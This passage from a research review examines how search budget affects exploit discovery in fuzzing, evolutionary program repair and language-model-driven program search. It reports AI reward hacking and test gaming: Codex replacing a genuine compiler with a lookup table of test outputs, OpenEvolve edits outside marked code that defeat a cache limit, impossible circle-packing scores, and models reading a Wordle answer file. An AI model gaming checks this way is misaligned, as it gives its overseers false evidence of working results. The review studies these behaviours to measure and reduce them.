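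If none of the million inputs exposed a bug, 1 in 25,000 is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will, because the first bug would count as a new behaviour. The same argument would work for the first exploit in a search. The limit applies to a single input, and the chance of finding a bug is higher over a long run, since any of the 25 new paths expected in the next million inputs could expose one. The limit also covers only bugs that the fuzzer can reach and the researcher's tools can recognise. Böhme gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low, a bug that a fuzzer cannot discover if it cannot generate that event.

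The estimate assumes that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it adds to the corpus, which causes *adaptive bias*. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not start with the right few bytes. After a million inputs, all rejected, the fuzzer has exercised only three paths exactly once. It then gets past the check by luck, and the next 1,000 inputs reveal 50 new paths. The chance that an input reveals a new path is now about 1 in 20, but the estimate is at most 53 in 1,001,000, or about 1 in 19,000, because it averages over all the rejected files.

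For *STADS*, Böhme tested the estimators on AFL runs of six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing. The estimators became less biased and more precise as the runs got longer, despite the feedback. This is encouraging but not decisive, since the estimates may improve in long runs partly because the fuzzer has nearly stopped finding anything. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme treats correcting adaptive bias as an open problem and suggests measuring the bias during a run by comparing earlier predictions with what the fuzzer found.

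Selection by fitness would distort the estimate further. It may copy a new, high-scoring behaviour hundreds of times within a few generations, so that the behaviour no longer counts as seen once and the estimate is too low. After one lineage takes over the population, behaviours seen once in extinct lineages still count, which makes the estimate too high if the search can no longer find anything near them. Good–Turing therefore suits purely random search better than an evolving population.

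### Real bugs with built-in detectors

Most fuzzing experiments cannot measure how many bugs a fuzzer missed. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) addressed this by taking 118 real bugs from old reports and fixes and putting them back into current versions of seven widely used programs. A small detector added to each bug records when an input *reaches* the faulty line and when it *triggers* the bug by meeting the condition for the fault.

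A fuzzer can reach a bug long before triggering it. All seven fuzzers in the experiment reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about 10 seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. For an exploit, the equivalent delay would be the time between the first candidate that touches a flaw in the scoring and the first that gains from it.

The experiment ran each of seven fuzzers on each program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days, using 200,000 processor-hours in total. In the 24-hour runs, the fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. All seven consistently found the same 17 easy bugs, while 19 of the 43 took more than 20 hours on average.

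Hazimeh and colleagues treated runs that missed a bug as censored and used the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a method from medical statistics that estimates the probability that a bug is still undiscovered at each point in time. If all ten runs last 24 hours and six find the bug, the estimate at 24 hours is 40%. Averaging the discovery times of only the six successful runs would make the bug look easier to find than it is. The estimator is more useful when runs stop at different times, because it counts each run only for as long as it lasted.

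Longer runs also changed the ranking of the fuzzers, which a comparison at a single budget would not have shown. Honggfuzz was faster than the others over 24 hours, but MOPT-AFL triggered 11 additional bugs after the first day, and honggfuzz triggered none of those even in seven days.

The 24-hour success rate also depends on the denominator. It is 80% of the 54 bugs for which Hazimeh and colleagues had a triggering input, or 36% of all 118. Nobody knows whether the other 64 can be triggered. An experiment with planted loopholes in a fitness function needs a working exploit for each one. Otherwise, a rate of zero could mean either that the search missed the loophole or that the loophole was impossible to use.

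A detector written as an ordinary "if" statement can also change the search it measures, because a coverage-guided fuzzer treats the inside of the statement as new code and keeps any input that enters it. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore wrote detectors that carry out the same instructions whether or not an input triggers the bug.

Artificial bugs can be unrepresentative as well. The older benchmark LAVA-M inserts thousands of copies of one simple type of bug, triggered when part of the input matches a particular value. In the program with the most of these bugs, AFL++ triggered 819 over ten runs and AFL triggered one, largely because AFL++ has a technique for matching such values. The result is weak evidence of how the two fuzzers compare on real bugs.

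### Too few runs and too many crashes

Fuzzing runs are easy to repeat, but researchers have often failed to take advantage of this. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers. Seventeen did not state the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues infer that each used one. Of the 15 that reported several runs, 12 gave no measure of how much the results varied.

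In their own experiments, usually with at least 30 runs of 24 hours, one run of AFL on the program nm found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of a newer version, AFLFast, found around 800. The medians of 30 runs were 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two runs would have wrongly favored AFL.

Short runs also gave misleading results. The median AFL run on gif2png found no crashes in 13 hours but had found 39 after 24. Someone who stopped at 13 hours could easily have concluded that the discovery rate would stay at zero. On nm with a different seed corpus, AFLFast was ahead by 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but AFL was ahead by 14 to 8 after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant.

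Counting crashes can greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. The fuzzer AFL treats a crash as unique if the program took a sufficiently different route to it, but many routes can lead to the same bug. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for the program cxxfilt and ran each of them on 812 later versions of it. They grouped inputs that stopped causing crashes after the same repair, and nine repairs accounted for nearly all the inputs.

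AFLFast found significantly more unique crashes than AFL on this program, but the difference in the number of bugs was smaller and not quite significant. The number of crashes in a run was only weakly related to the number of bugs.

One bug accounted for 31,103 of the inputs and another for only two. These counts support Böhme and Falk's assumption that bugs vary enormously in how hard they are to find, although the counts also depend on the fuzzers' feedback and on how AFL counts crashes.

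Exploits could be counted by the same method. Two candidates would count as using the same exploit if one repair to the scoring program stopped both from gaining by that exploit. Researchers could apply each repair separately and rescore every saved candidate, instead of judging by how similar the candidates look.

### From bugs to fitness exploits

A fuzzer keeps inputs that are new, while a fitness search keeps candidates that score well. This difference matters most after the first discovery. AFL records a crash and continues searching from a varied corpus, so it can find several unrelated bugs in one run. In a fitness search, takeover by high-scoring candidates can remove those that might have led to other exploits, so the number of distinct exploits per run should flatten sooner than the number of bugs a fuzzer finds.

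The time to the first discovery is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so its data record this time. They support the prediction that the exploit rate on a single task follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the budget, and that the average over many tasks of varying difficulty rises more steadily.

The position and steepness of the curve are unlikely to carry over from fuzzing to evolutionary search. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves a partial step towards a bug if it reaches new code, whether or not the step is useful. A fitness search depends on the score of each step, so it may find an exploit much faster than a fuzzer would if every step raises the score, and much more slowly if the steps lower it.

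Klees and colleagues ran AFL on the video program FFmpeg with and without coverage feedback. The median numbers of unique crashes after 24 hours were:

| Starting input | With coverage feedback | Without coverage feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 382.5 | 0 |
| One valid video | 102 | 5,000 |

These crash counts are inflated, so they do not measure how many bugs each method found, but they show that the effect of feedback can reverse when the starting input changes. An experiment on exploits should therefore hold the starting population fixed while it varies the budget, then repeat the test with another starting population.

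Bug counts also don't measure severity or what a search returns. A fuzzer reports every crash, but a fitness search returns an exploit only if it outscores the honest solutions.

Exploits are also harder to detect than crashes, because many of them look like ordinary successful candidates. Magma contains a similar bug, in which two functions of the image library libpng can report different sizes for the same colour table. The bug causes no crash and standard error-detecting tools do not detect it, so a fuzzer could trigger it thousands of times without anyone knowing, unless somebody had already written a detector.

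Fuzzing experiments use much larger budgets than many evolutionary searches. Böhme and Falk selected OSS-Fuzz programs that could run more than 1,000 inputs per second, which gives over 21 million evaluations in six hours. A fuzzer at that speed runs 200 evaluations in a fifth of a second, as many as a search with 200 language-model proposals. A language model's proposals are far less random than a fuzzer's mutations, so the two counts are not equivalent, and there is no established way to convert between them.

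## Test-suite exploits in evolutionary program repair

An automatic program repair system starts with a faulty program and its *test suite*, a set of inputs with their correct outputs. It tries changes to the code, called *patches*, until the program passes every test. The proxy score is based on the tests passed, and the true objective is a program without the bug, so a patch that passes every test without fixing the bug is an exploit.

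GenProg is the best-known evolutionary repair system and the source of the anecdote about deleted answer files. Its developers ran it repeatedly on a fixed set of bugs, stated the limits of each run and published the patches. Other researchers could then check the patches years later, which is not possible for most of the anecdotes.

### How GenProg evolves a patch

Each candidate is a list of edits to the faulty program. GenProg never writes new code. An edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with such a copy. The search works as follows:

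1. Create 40 candidates, each with one random edit, mostly to statements that run in the failing tests.
2. Score each candidate on the failing tests, which count double, and on a random tenth of the other tests.
3. Run the full test suite on any candidate that passes all of these. If it passes everything, stop and return it.
4. Select parents by tournament and combine their lists of edits in pairs to make children.
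5. Add one random edit to every parent and child, and return to step 2.

A run stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so a better patch can never replace a wrong one that passed. Giving the same runs a larger budget therefore cannot lower the share that return an exploit.

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, 2012) tested GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code. They launched ten runs per defect, each limited to 12 hours or 10 generations of 40 candidates, which is about 400 evaluations. Unsuccessful runs on three of the programs, including the PHP interpreter, ended at the 12-hour limit, so the evaluation budget was not the same for every program. GenProg reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects, at an average cost of $7.32 each.

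### What the accepted patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked all 414 patches that GenProg had reported for those 55 defects:

| Result of the audit | Patches |
|---|---|
| Gives a wrong output on GenProg's own tests | 304 |
| Passes GenProg's own tests but does not fix the bug | 105 |
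| Correct | 5 |

Only 18 of the 55 defects had a patch that actually passed the tests, and only two had a correct one. Two members of the audit team, Long and Rinard, had also built rival repair systems, but the verdicts do not depend on their opinion. For each wrong patch, the team had a test that exposed the fault, and the correct patches behaved the same way as the developers' fixes.

The audit counts patches instead of runs, but a run returns at most one patch. If all 414 patches came from the original experiment's 1,050 runs, about 39% of runs returned an exploit, and about 10% returned an exploit that passed the tests as the programs' developers had intended them. These are exploit rates per run, but they cover only one budget and pool 50 defects for which no run returned a patch with 55 for which about three-quarters of runs did.

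All 304 patches in the top row exploited flaws in the scoring of two programs. For PHP, GenProg ran a test script written in PHP on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect the grader as well as the program. If a patch made the test script crash, GenProg could count the test as passed. This accounts for 167 of the 196 PHP patches. (The audit gives 138 in one place, but only 167 is consistent with its total.) For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not the image it produced, and GenProg accepted 137 wrong patches as a result.

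The other 105 wrong patches exploited gaps in the test suites. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a line or making a function return early. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature.

The severity of these exploits varied widely. One libtiff patch removed a faulty safety check and brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In such cases, the unrepaired program is a better honest baseline than any candidate patch, since it works on most inputs. Another patch made a web server start despite an unknown setting in its configuration file, which is wrong but might be convenient.

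Deletion was so effective that Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only deletes code or makes similar changes. It goes through a fixed list of fewer than 1,700 such changes per defect. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Most of GenProg's test-passing exploits were therefore one edit away from the original program. A search needs few generations to find exploits like these, and it may find them in the first.

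### Evolution against random search

There is good reason to expect that evolution doesn't help GenProg find patches. Most of the 105 defects come with a single failing test, so a partial repair usually scores no better than the original program, and selection can't favor it. Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search can easily turn into random search in these conditions. Each evaluation would then be close to an independent draw, and only the number of evaluations would matter.

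The repair system RSRepair replaces GenProg's evolution with random search. Its developers reported patches for all 24 defects they tried, with fewer trials than GenProg needed. However, they chose all 24 from the 55 that GenProg had supposedly repaired and used the same flawed scoring, so the comparison mostly measures how quickly each system finds patches that do not work.

The audit's per-defect results allow a better comparison. On those 24 defects, GenProg had test-passing patches for 12 and RSRepair for 10. Both had correct patches for the same two defects. Qi and colleagues checked only the first five RSRepair patches for each defect, so RSRepair's count could be an underestimate. At this budget, evolution seems to have added little to the discovery of either exploits or real repairs.

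This may not hold for exploits that need several edits, because evolution can't show an advantage when nearly every successful patch is a single deletion. Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest (2012), in *Representations and Operators for Improving Evolutionary Software Repair*, found that the design of the search did matter. With better ways of combining and mutating patches, GenProg repaired 60 of the 105 defects instead of 55, and was 17–43% faster on the harder ones. But they still counted any patch that GenProg accepted as a repair, so some or all of the improvement may have been in finding exploits.

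### Stronger tests with the budget unchanged

Qi and colleagues also corrected the scoring and added tests that exposed each wrong patch. They then reran GenProg with the same defects and random seeds that had produced wrong patches. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those defects, GenProg produced no patches.

The exploit rate in those runs fell from 100% to zero with no change in the search budget. At least for this set of defects, the quality of the scoring mattered far more than any plausible change in the number of generations. The improved tests did not lead to more correct patches, perhaps because GenProg could generate few of them. The reruns do not rule out further exploits that would take more than 10 generations to find.

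Other evidence suggests that patches often fit the particular tests used to select them. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, cite a study of GenProg and RSRepair on small student programs, in which patches that passed one test suite typically failed another that the search had not used. They also cite a replication on 224 defects in Java programs, which included GenProg and Kali. Its researchers analysed 42 test-passing patches by hand and found only 8 that were undoubtedly correct.

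Adding tests also makes each evaluation slower. Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, used an early version of GenProg on a bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of 2008. The success rate was 72% with 7 tests and 75% with 24, but the average time to a repair rose from 56 seconds to 641. Adding tests under a fixed time limit therefore also reduces the number of evaluations.

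### Enlarging the space of candidate patches

A system can also consider more kinds of patches. Long and Rinard studied this with their systems SPR and Prophet, which list possible changes, rank them and test them in order instead of evolving patches. SPR ranks the changes by handwritten rules, and Prophet by a statistical model trained on patches by human programmers. The results are evidence about how common exploits are among candidate patches, but not about selection, takeover or generations.

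Long and Rinard used 69 of GenProg's 105 defects, because the other 36 were deliberate changes to the programs rather than bugs. The two baseline systems edit the 200 statements most likely to contain the fault. Long and Rinard varied this number from 100 to 2,000, and also allowed richer conditions in "if" statements and more complicated replacements for values. Only 24 defects had a correct patch in any of the 16 search spaces. They ran both systems on those 24 for 12 hours per defect in each space.

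The table shows Prophet's results on the 24 defects, adding together the figures that Long and Rinard give separately for PHP and the other programs:

| Search space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First passing patch is correct | First passing patch is wrong | No passing patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 statements (baseline) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
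| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contains correct patches for five more defects than the baseline, but Prophet returns correct patches for nine fewer. Among defects with a correct patch in the space, a wrong patch comes first for four in the baseline and 11 in the largest space.

In the middle rows, with ten times as many statements, Prophet spent more of its 12 hours on patches that failed the tests and ran out of time more often. The number of wrong results did not change. Richer conditions did not cause more timeouts, but they added many more ways to write a condition that happened to pass the tests, and the number of wrong results rose from 7 to 11. A larger space therefore leads to more exploits when it has a higher density of them, not just because it is larger. SPR returned a wrong patch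 first for 10 defects in the baseline and 9 in the largest space, while its timeouts rose from 3 to 8.

Long and Rinard also recorded every passing patch that the systems found in 12 hours, not just the first. Prophet found 2,849 passing patches for the 24 defects in the baseline, of which 25 were correct, and 8,102 in the largest space, of which 11 were correct. PHP had far fewer wrong patches, with tens of passing patches per defect compared with hundreds or more for the other programs. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while no other program in the set has more than 773.

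### Did anyone vary the number of generations?

None of the experiments described so far changed the number of generations or the population size while keeping everything else fixed. The audit changed the tests, RSRepair changed the algorithm, and Long and Rinard changed the search space. Le Goues, Weimer and Forrest studied the representation of patches, crossover, mutation and the choice of statements to edit, with a default of 40 candidates and 10 generations.

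In the 2012 evaluation, Le Goues and colleagues write that "increasing the number of generations has a minimal effect", citing a graph from the 2009 paper. The graph shows the population's average score in each generation, over 70 runs on the Zune bug. It does not compare runs with different generation limits, and an average score reveals little about when a single candidate first passes. Forrest and colleagues themselves say that they "have not experimented with parameter values".

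Their paper nevertheless contains some of the best data on the timing of exploits. They ran GenProg 100 times on each of 11 small defects and reported how often it found a patch and, from 20 trials per program, in which generation on average. Qi and colleagues later found that the published patches for nine of these defects were wrong. The two exceptions were programs of fewer than 30 lines. If the published patches are typical of all the runs, the figures for the other nine programs are exploit rates and discovery times:

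| Program | Runs that found a patch | Average generation when found |
|---|---|---|
| look (System V) | 100% | 1.6 |
| uniq | 100% | 1.8 |
| look (Ultrix) | 99% | 1.0 |
| deroff | 97% | 1.0 |
| atris | 82% | 6.4 |
| nullhttpd | 36% | 7.5 |
| units | 7% | 6.3 |
| indent | 7% | 5.2 |
| flex | 5% | 1.2 |

On the top four programs, nearly every run found the exploit within the first few generations, so a longer search could hardly raise the rate. Each run lasted up to 20 generations, so if runs on the bottom three had had a small, constant chance of success per generation, the successes would have come around generation 10 on average. They came earlier, especially for flex, which suggests that a run either finds the exploit early or is unlikely to find it at all.

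This is weak evidence for a plateau, because the averages for the rarer cases are based on few successes. Also, a run of 20 generations was two searches of 10. If the first found nothing, GenProg discarded the population and started again with half the mutation rate and without editing statements that the passing tests also ran. The second search may therefore have been less effective than the first.

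The stopping rule limits what a longer search could change. In Prophet's baseline space, only two of the 24 defects had no passing patch after 12 hours, and neither had a correct patch in the space. With unlimited time, Prophet could have returned up to nine wrong patches instead of seven, but no more than 15 correct ones. The equivalent limits for GenProg are less certain. Qi and colleagues report that SPR's search space has correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of these are in GenProg's space. GenProg had already found correct patches for two defects, so most of the additional patches from a longer run with the original tests would probably have been wrong. No experiment here continued the same GenProg runs beyond their original limits, so we don't know how many more patches they would have found or how quickly.

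## Exploits in program search driven by language models

GenProg could only delete, copy or replace statements that were already in the faulty program, and nearly all of its test-passing patches amounted to a single deletion. A language model can write new code, including code that detects the test inputs or changes what the scoring program measures, so a search that uses one may be able to find many more exploits.

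The best-known searches of this kind are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of past programs, favouring high scores.
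2. Write a prompt that contains the parent's code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving it.
3. Ask the language model for an edit to the code.
4. Run the edited program and score it with the evaluator.
5. Save the program and its score in the archive, and return to step 1.

Both systems divide the archive into *islands*, separate populations that occasionally copy their best programs to one another. This should slow takeover, because an exploit that fills one island still has to be copied to the others.

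### Iterations, runs and tokens

Researchers state the budget of these searches in iterations, runs (which many papers call *seeds*) or tokens. An iteration normally produces one proposal.

Systems can differ greatly in how many tokens they use per proposal. Ishibashi and colleagues compared OpenEvolve with their own system, Vesper, giving both the same model (gpt-5.2-codex) and 40 million tokens per run. OpenEvolve asks the model for a single reply per proposal and averaged 1,510 programs per run. Vesper uses a coding agent, which reads files, runs code and corrects its mistakes before submitting a program. With its optional features switched off, it averaged 452.

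Coding agents also make evaluations harder to count. An agent can test a program many times before submitting it, but the search records only the final score. If the agent finds a scoring flaw during its own tests, the discovery may have taken dozens of unlogged evaluations.

### Does the gap close with more steps?

The most detailed data on how scores change during a search come from *SpecBench*, a benchmark Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, visible tests (59 on average) and held-out tests (93 on average).

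The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a held-out test might require all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets of tests for every task, so a perfect score is possible.

Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with models from several other companies. They combined the agents with three search strategies:

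- **AIDE** builds a tree of programs and normally extends the one with the highest visible score.
- **Linear** revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- **Autoresearch** also revises one program repeatedly, but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

They report 2,046 runs in total, though their counts for the three agents add up to 1,912.

They calculated the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates after every step and summarised the gaps by their *interquartile mean*, which is the average of the middle half, and their *90th percentile*, which only the largest tenth exceed.

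The interquartile mean of the gap never reached zero for any agent. OpenCode had the largest typical gap for most of the search, while the gaps for Codex and Claude Code started smaller and grew in later steps. The typical gap also grew under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile of the gap remained high throughout and often rose.

These curves can't show how the exploit rate changes, because both summaries can miss a rare exploit. If the share of runs that return an exploit rose from 1% to 8% during the search, the interquartile mean would hardly change, because nearly all of those runs would be in a quarter that it leaves out. The 90th percentile would still be the gap of an ordinary unfinished program, because fewer than a tenth of runs would have an exploit.

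The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates can also grow while the program improves, even if the search doesn't select lucky candidates. If the visible rate rises from 50% to 95% and the held-out rate from 45% to 70%, the gap grows from 5 points to 25, but the program is much better.

The steps within a run are not independent. Each program is a revision of an earlier one, so a flaw that appears at step 10 may still be there at step 50. The appropriate unit is therefore the run, and counting steps overstates the amount of data. The results also cannot show the effect of population size, because none of the three strategies maintains a breeding population. Linear and Autoresearch follow a single chain, and AIDE extends one branch of a tree at a time.

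### An exploit share at two budgets

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study in which they measured hacking at two budgets. Three language models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, over 100 steps. The proxy score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the true objective was the training speed of a full model that used it. The team labelled a result as hacking if the kernel became faster on its own but training did not. Their measure of hacking rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

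The study describes the measure as the share of results that were hacking in one place, and as the share of tasks with a faster kernel minus the share with faster training in another. The two descriptions give the same number only if training never becomes faster without a faster kernel. The study gives 73.8% as the overall share of hacking on these tasks, so the 57.8% is probably either the difference between the kernel and training shares or a result from only some of the runs.

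Much of the rise could have occurred without any exploits. A kernel that accounts for 1% of training time can become twice as fast without measurably speeding up training. Suppose this is true of two-thirds of faster kernels, and the search finds a faster kernel for 40% of tasks by step 10 and 87% by step 100. The measured share of hacking would then rise from 27% to 58%, even if no program exploited the scoring.

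Some exploits were real, such as switching off the gradient calculations that training needs. A separate count of these at steps 10 and 100 would have been good evidence about the exploit rate.

### What the gap consists of

Most of the gap in SpecBench comes from unfinished engineering. Zhao and colleagues inspected representative programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, a program's features did not work together or the program failed in edge cases.

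In one example, an agent wrote a database in which each command had its own code. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because a grouping command could not find the columns that a join had created. The individual commands still worked, so the program had made real progress towards the true objective.

Unfinished engineering would also explain why larger tasks have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. However, size explained only 21% of the variation.

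Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although nearly all models had almost perfect visible scores. One would expect this if the weaker models were worse at making features work together, so it doesn't show that they looked for exploits more often.

Making the visible tests harder had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. In the GenProg reruns, by contrast, better tests removed the exploits completely. Adding tests can block patches that delete features without making an agent able to write a compiler.

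### When a search drops a genuine program

SpecBench contains one clear exploit. In an AIDE run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. In a later attempt, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, a standard compiler available on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced the stored output. AIDE selected it because it passed more visible tests than the genuine one.

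The results for the two programs are below, together with those for a much larger compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, outside the benchmark:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points | Held-out loss against the supervised compiler, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 | 83 |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | 40 |
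| Compiler written under supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | 0 |

The exploit's severity is 43 points measured against the genuine compiler from the same run, and 83 points against the compiler written under supervision. It would be 100 points against the task's reference program, which passes every test. The gap is misleading even for the legitimate compilers, because the weaker one has the smaller gap. Some AIDE runs on this task had a gap of zero because they never produced a working compiler.

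The strategy affects whether an exploit like this becomes the output. Autoresearch would also have kept the lookup table, because it scored higher on the visible tests. Linear would have returned it only if it was the last version.

Something similar happened in a search for ways to save memory in language models. A language model's *KV cache* stores data about every token the model has read, and it can become very large for long texts. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that decide which entries to keep. In the runs described here, each program could keep 17% of the cache, and its score depended on how well the model still answered questions about the text.

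The programs ranked the cache entries and returned the top ones. In two of four runs of 500 iterations, the search removed the code that selected the top entries, so the program returned every entry. The evaluator did not check how many entries a program kept, so both programs scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for an uncompressed cache. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and limited both programs to 12% of the cache, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

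The same exploit later appeared in a run of 1,500 iterations across 12 islands. The code that selected the top entries was now outside the part of the program marked as editable, but OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt did not mention the markings. The search edited code outside the marked part twice. The first edit, early in the run, removed 17 of the 22 fields in a data structure, and Poudel and colleagues do not report that it raised the score. The second, at iteration 1,264, was the exploit.

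At iteration 1,073, the best program in this run was a legitimate one that scored 90.7. The exploit scored 95.6, taking the lead by only five points. A legitimate program was unlikely to retake the lead, because the model would have had to answer questions better with a small part of the cache than with all of it.

The runs with known outcomes that are relevant to this exploit are:

| Part of the program marked as editable | Iterations | Completed runs | Runs in which the exploit had the top score |
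|---|---|---|---|
| Less restricted | 500 | 5 | 2 |
| Scoring formula only | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| Scoring formula only | 1,500 | 1 | 1 |

The first row includes an earlier run with the same starting program, in which Poudel and colleagues report no exploit. With 2 exploits in 5 runs, the true rate could be from about 5% to 85%. The runs also differed in population size, number of islands and how randomly the language model chose its edits, so they are not exact replicates.

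The last two rows have only one run at each budget, so they are not a reliable comparison of budgets. Poudel and colleagues started three runs of 1,500 iterations, and two stalled before saving any results. Those two should not count as runs without an exploit, because nobody knows how far they got. The exploit in the third run appeared well after iteration 500, which shows that a longer search can find an exploit that the same search had missed at a smaller budget, but not how often this happens.

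### Counting flagged candidates

Vesper has a second agent that reads each scored program and decides whether it exploits the evaluator. If it does, Vesper does not use it as a parent. This gives the number of suspected exploits and the total number of programs checked. The accuracy of the exploit count depends on the agent's judgement, which Ishibashi and colleagues did not check against human reviewers.

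The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best valid scores are about 2.636. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the figures are averages of two runs:

| Model | Agents could search records of past attempts | Programs per run | Flagged per run | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 92 | 16.6% |
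| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 26 | 7.8% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0 | 0% |

For the second row, the text of the paper gives 29 flagged programs out of 352 instead of 26 out of 338.

These shares are not exploit rates per run. An average of 92 could mean that both runs had many flagged programs, or that one had 184 and the other none. The table also does not show when the first flagged program appeared.

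Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Runs without the detector support this. In those runs, gpt-5.2-codex reached a top score above 10 billion, which is impossible for circles in a unit square, both with and without access to past attempts. gpt-5.1-codex-mini never scored above 2.636. Across all conditions, at least four of the eight runs with the stronger model contained a suspected exploit, and none of the eight with the weaker model did. If the two models were equally prone to exploits and exactly four of the 16 runs had one, all four would come from the stronger model about one time in 26.

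SpecBench found the opposite pattern, where weaker models had larger gaps. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A stronger model may be better at both finishing a program and finding a flaw in the evaluator, which would reduce the gap from unfinished work but increase the number of exploits. A study that used only the gap could rank the models in the wrong order.

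The number of candidates does not seem to explain the exploits. OpenEvolve generated more than 9,000 programs over six runs on the same task, and none of them had an impossible score. Vesper's agents could read and run the code around the program they were editing, while OpenEvolve's model received only a prompt, so access may matter more than the number of evaluations. The two systems may also have used different versions of the evaluator.

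The exploits did surprisingly little harm to the search for valid programs. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the detector improved the results with gpt-5.2-codex, but their table doesn't support this. The best valid score was 2.63599 in both conditions without the detector, and 2.63599 and 2.63110 with it. The exploits may have done little harm because Vesper chooses 30% of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of programs, so an exploit at the top of the ranking can't stop all work on valid ones.

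### Reports from AlphaEvolve users

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. For each experiment, the user provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The search can take several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

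The mathematicians reported exploits repeatedly, and Bäuerle and colleagues call them a frequent failure. One user described a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what its length meant, so the evaluation function, though unchanged, could no longer rely on it. Before a search began, a separate agent checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the search, and users said closing them took a lot of work.

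This is better evidence than anecdotes, since the number of experiments and users is known. But the study does not report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit, so the rate is unknown. Bäuerle and colleagues logged the evaluation functions, running times and resulting programs, so they or others with access to the logs could calculate it.

A simple comparison of short and long experiments in those logs would be misleading. Users often ran a short experiment, looked for problems, revised the setup and started again, and left only the later versions running for days. The long experiments therefore had evaluation functions with fewer loopholes, so the exploit rate could appear to fall with budget even if it rose for every fixed evaluation function.

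### When hacking first appears in repeated games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games so that software could detect their use. In one experiment, language models played the word-guessing game Wordle with access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. The software recorded a hack if a model opened that file.

Roth and colleagues gave each of three models 20 runs of ten games, and the model remembered the earlier games in a run. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the file. Once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again. Two other models never opened the file.

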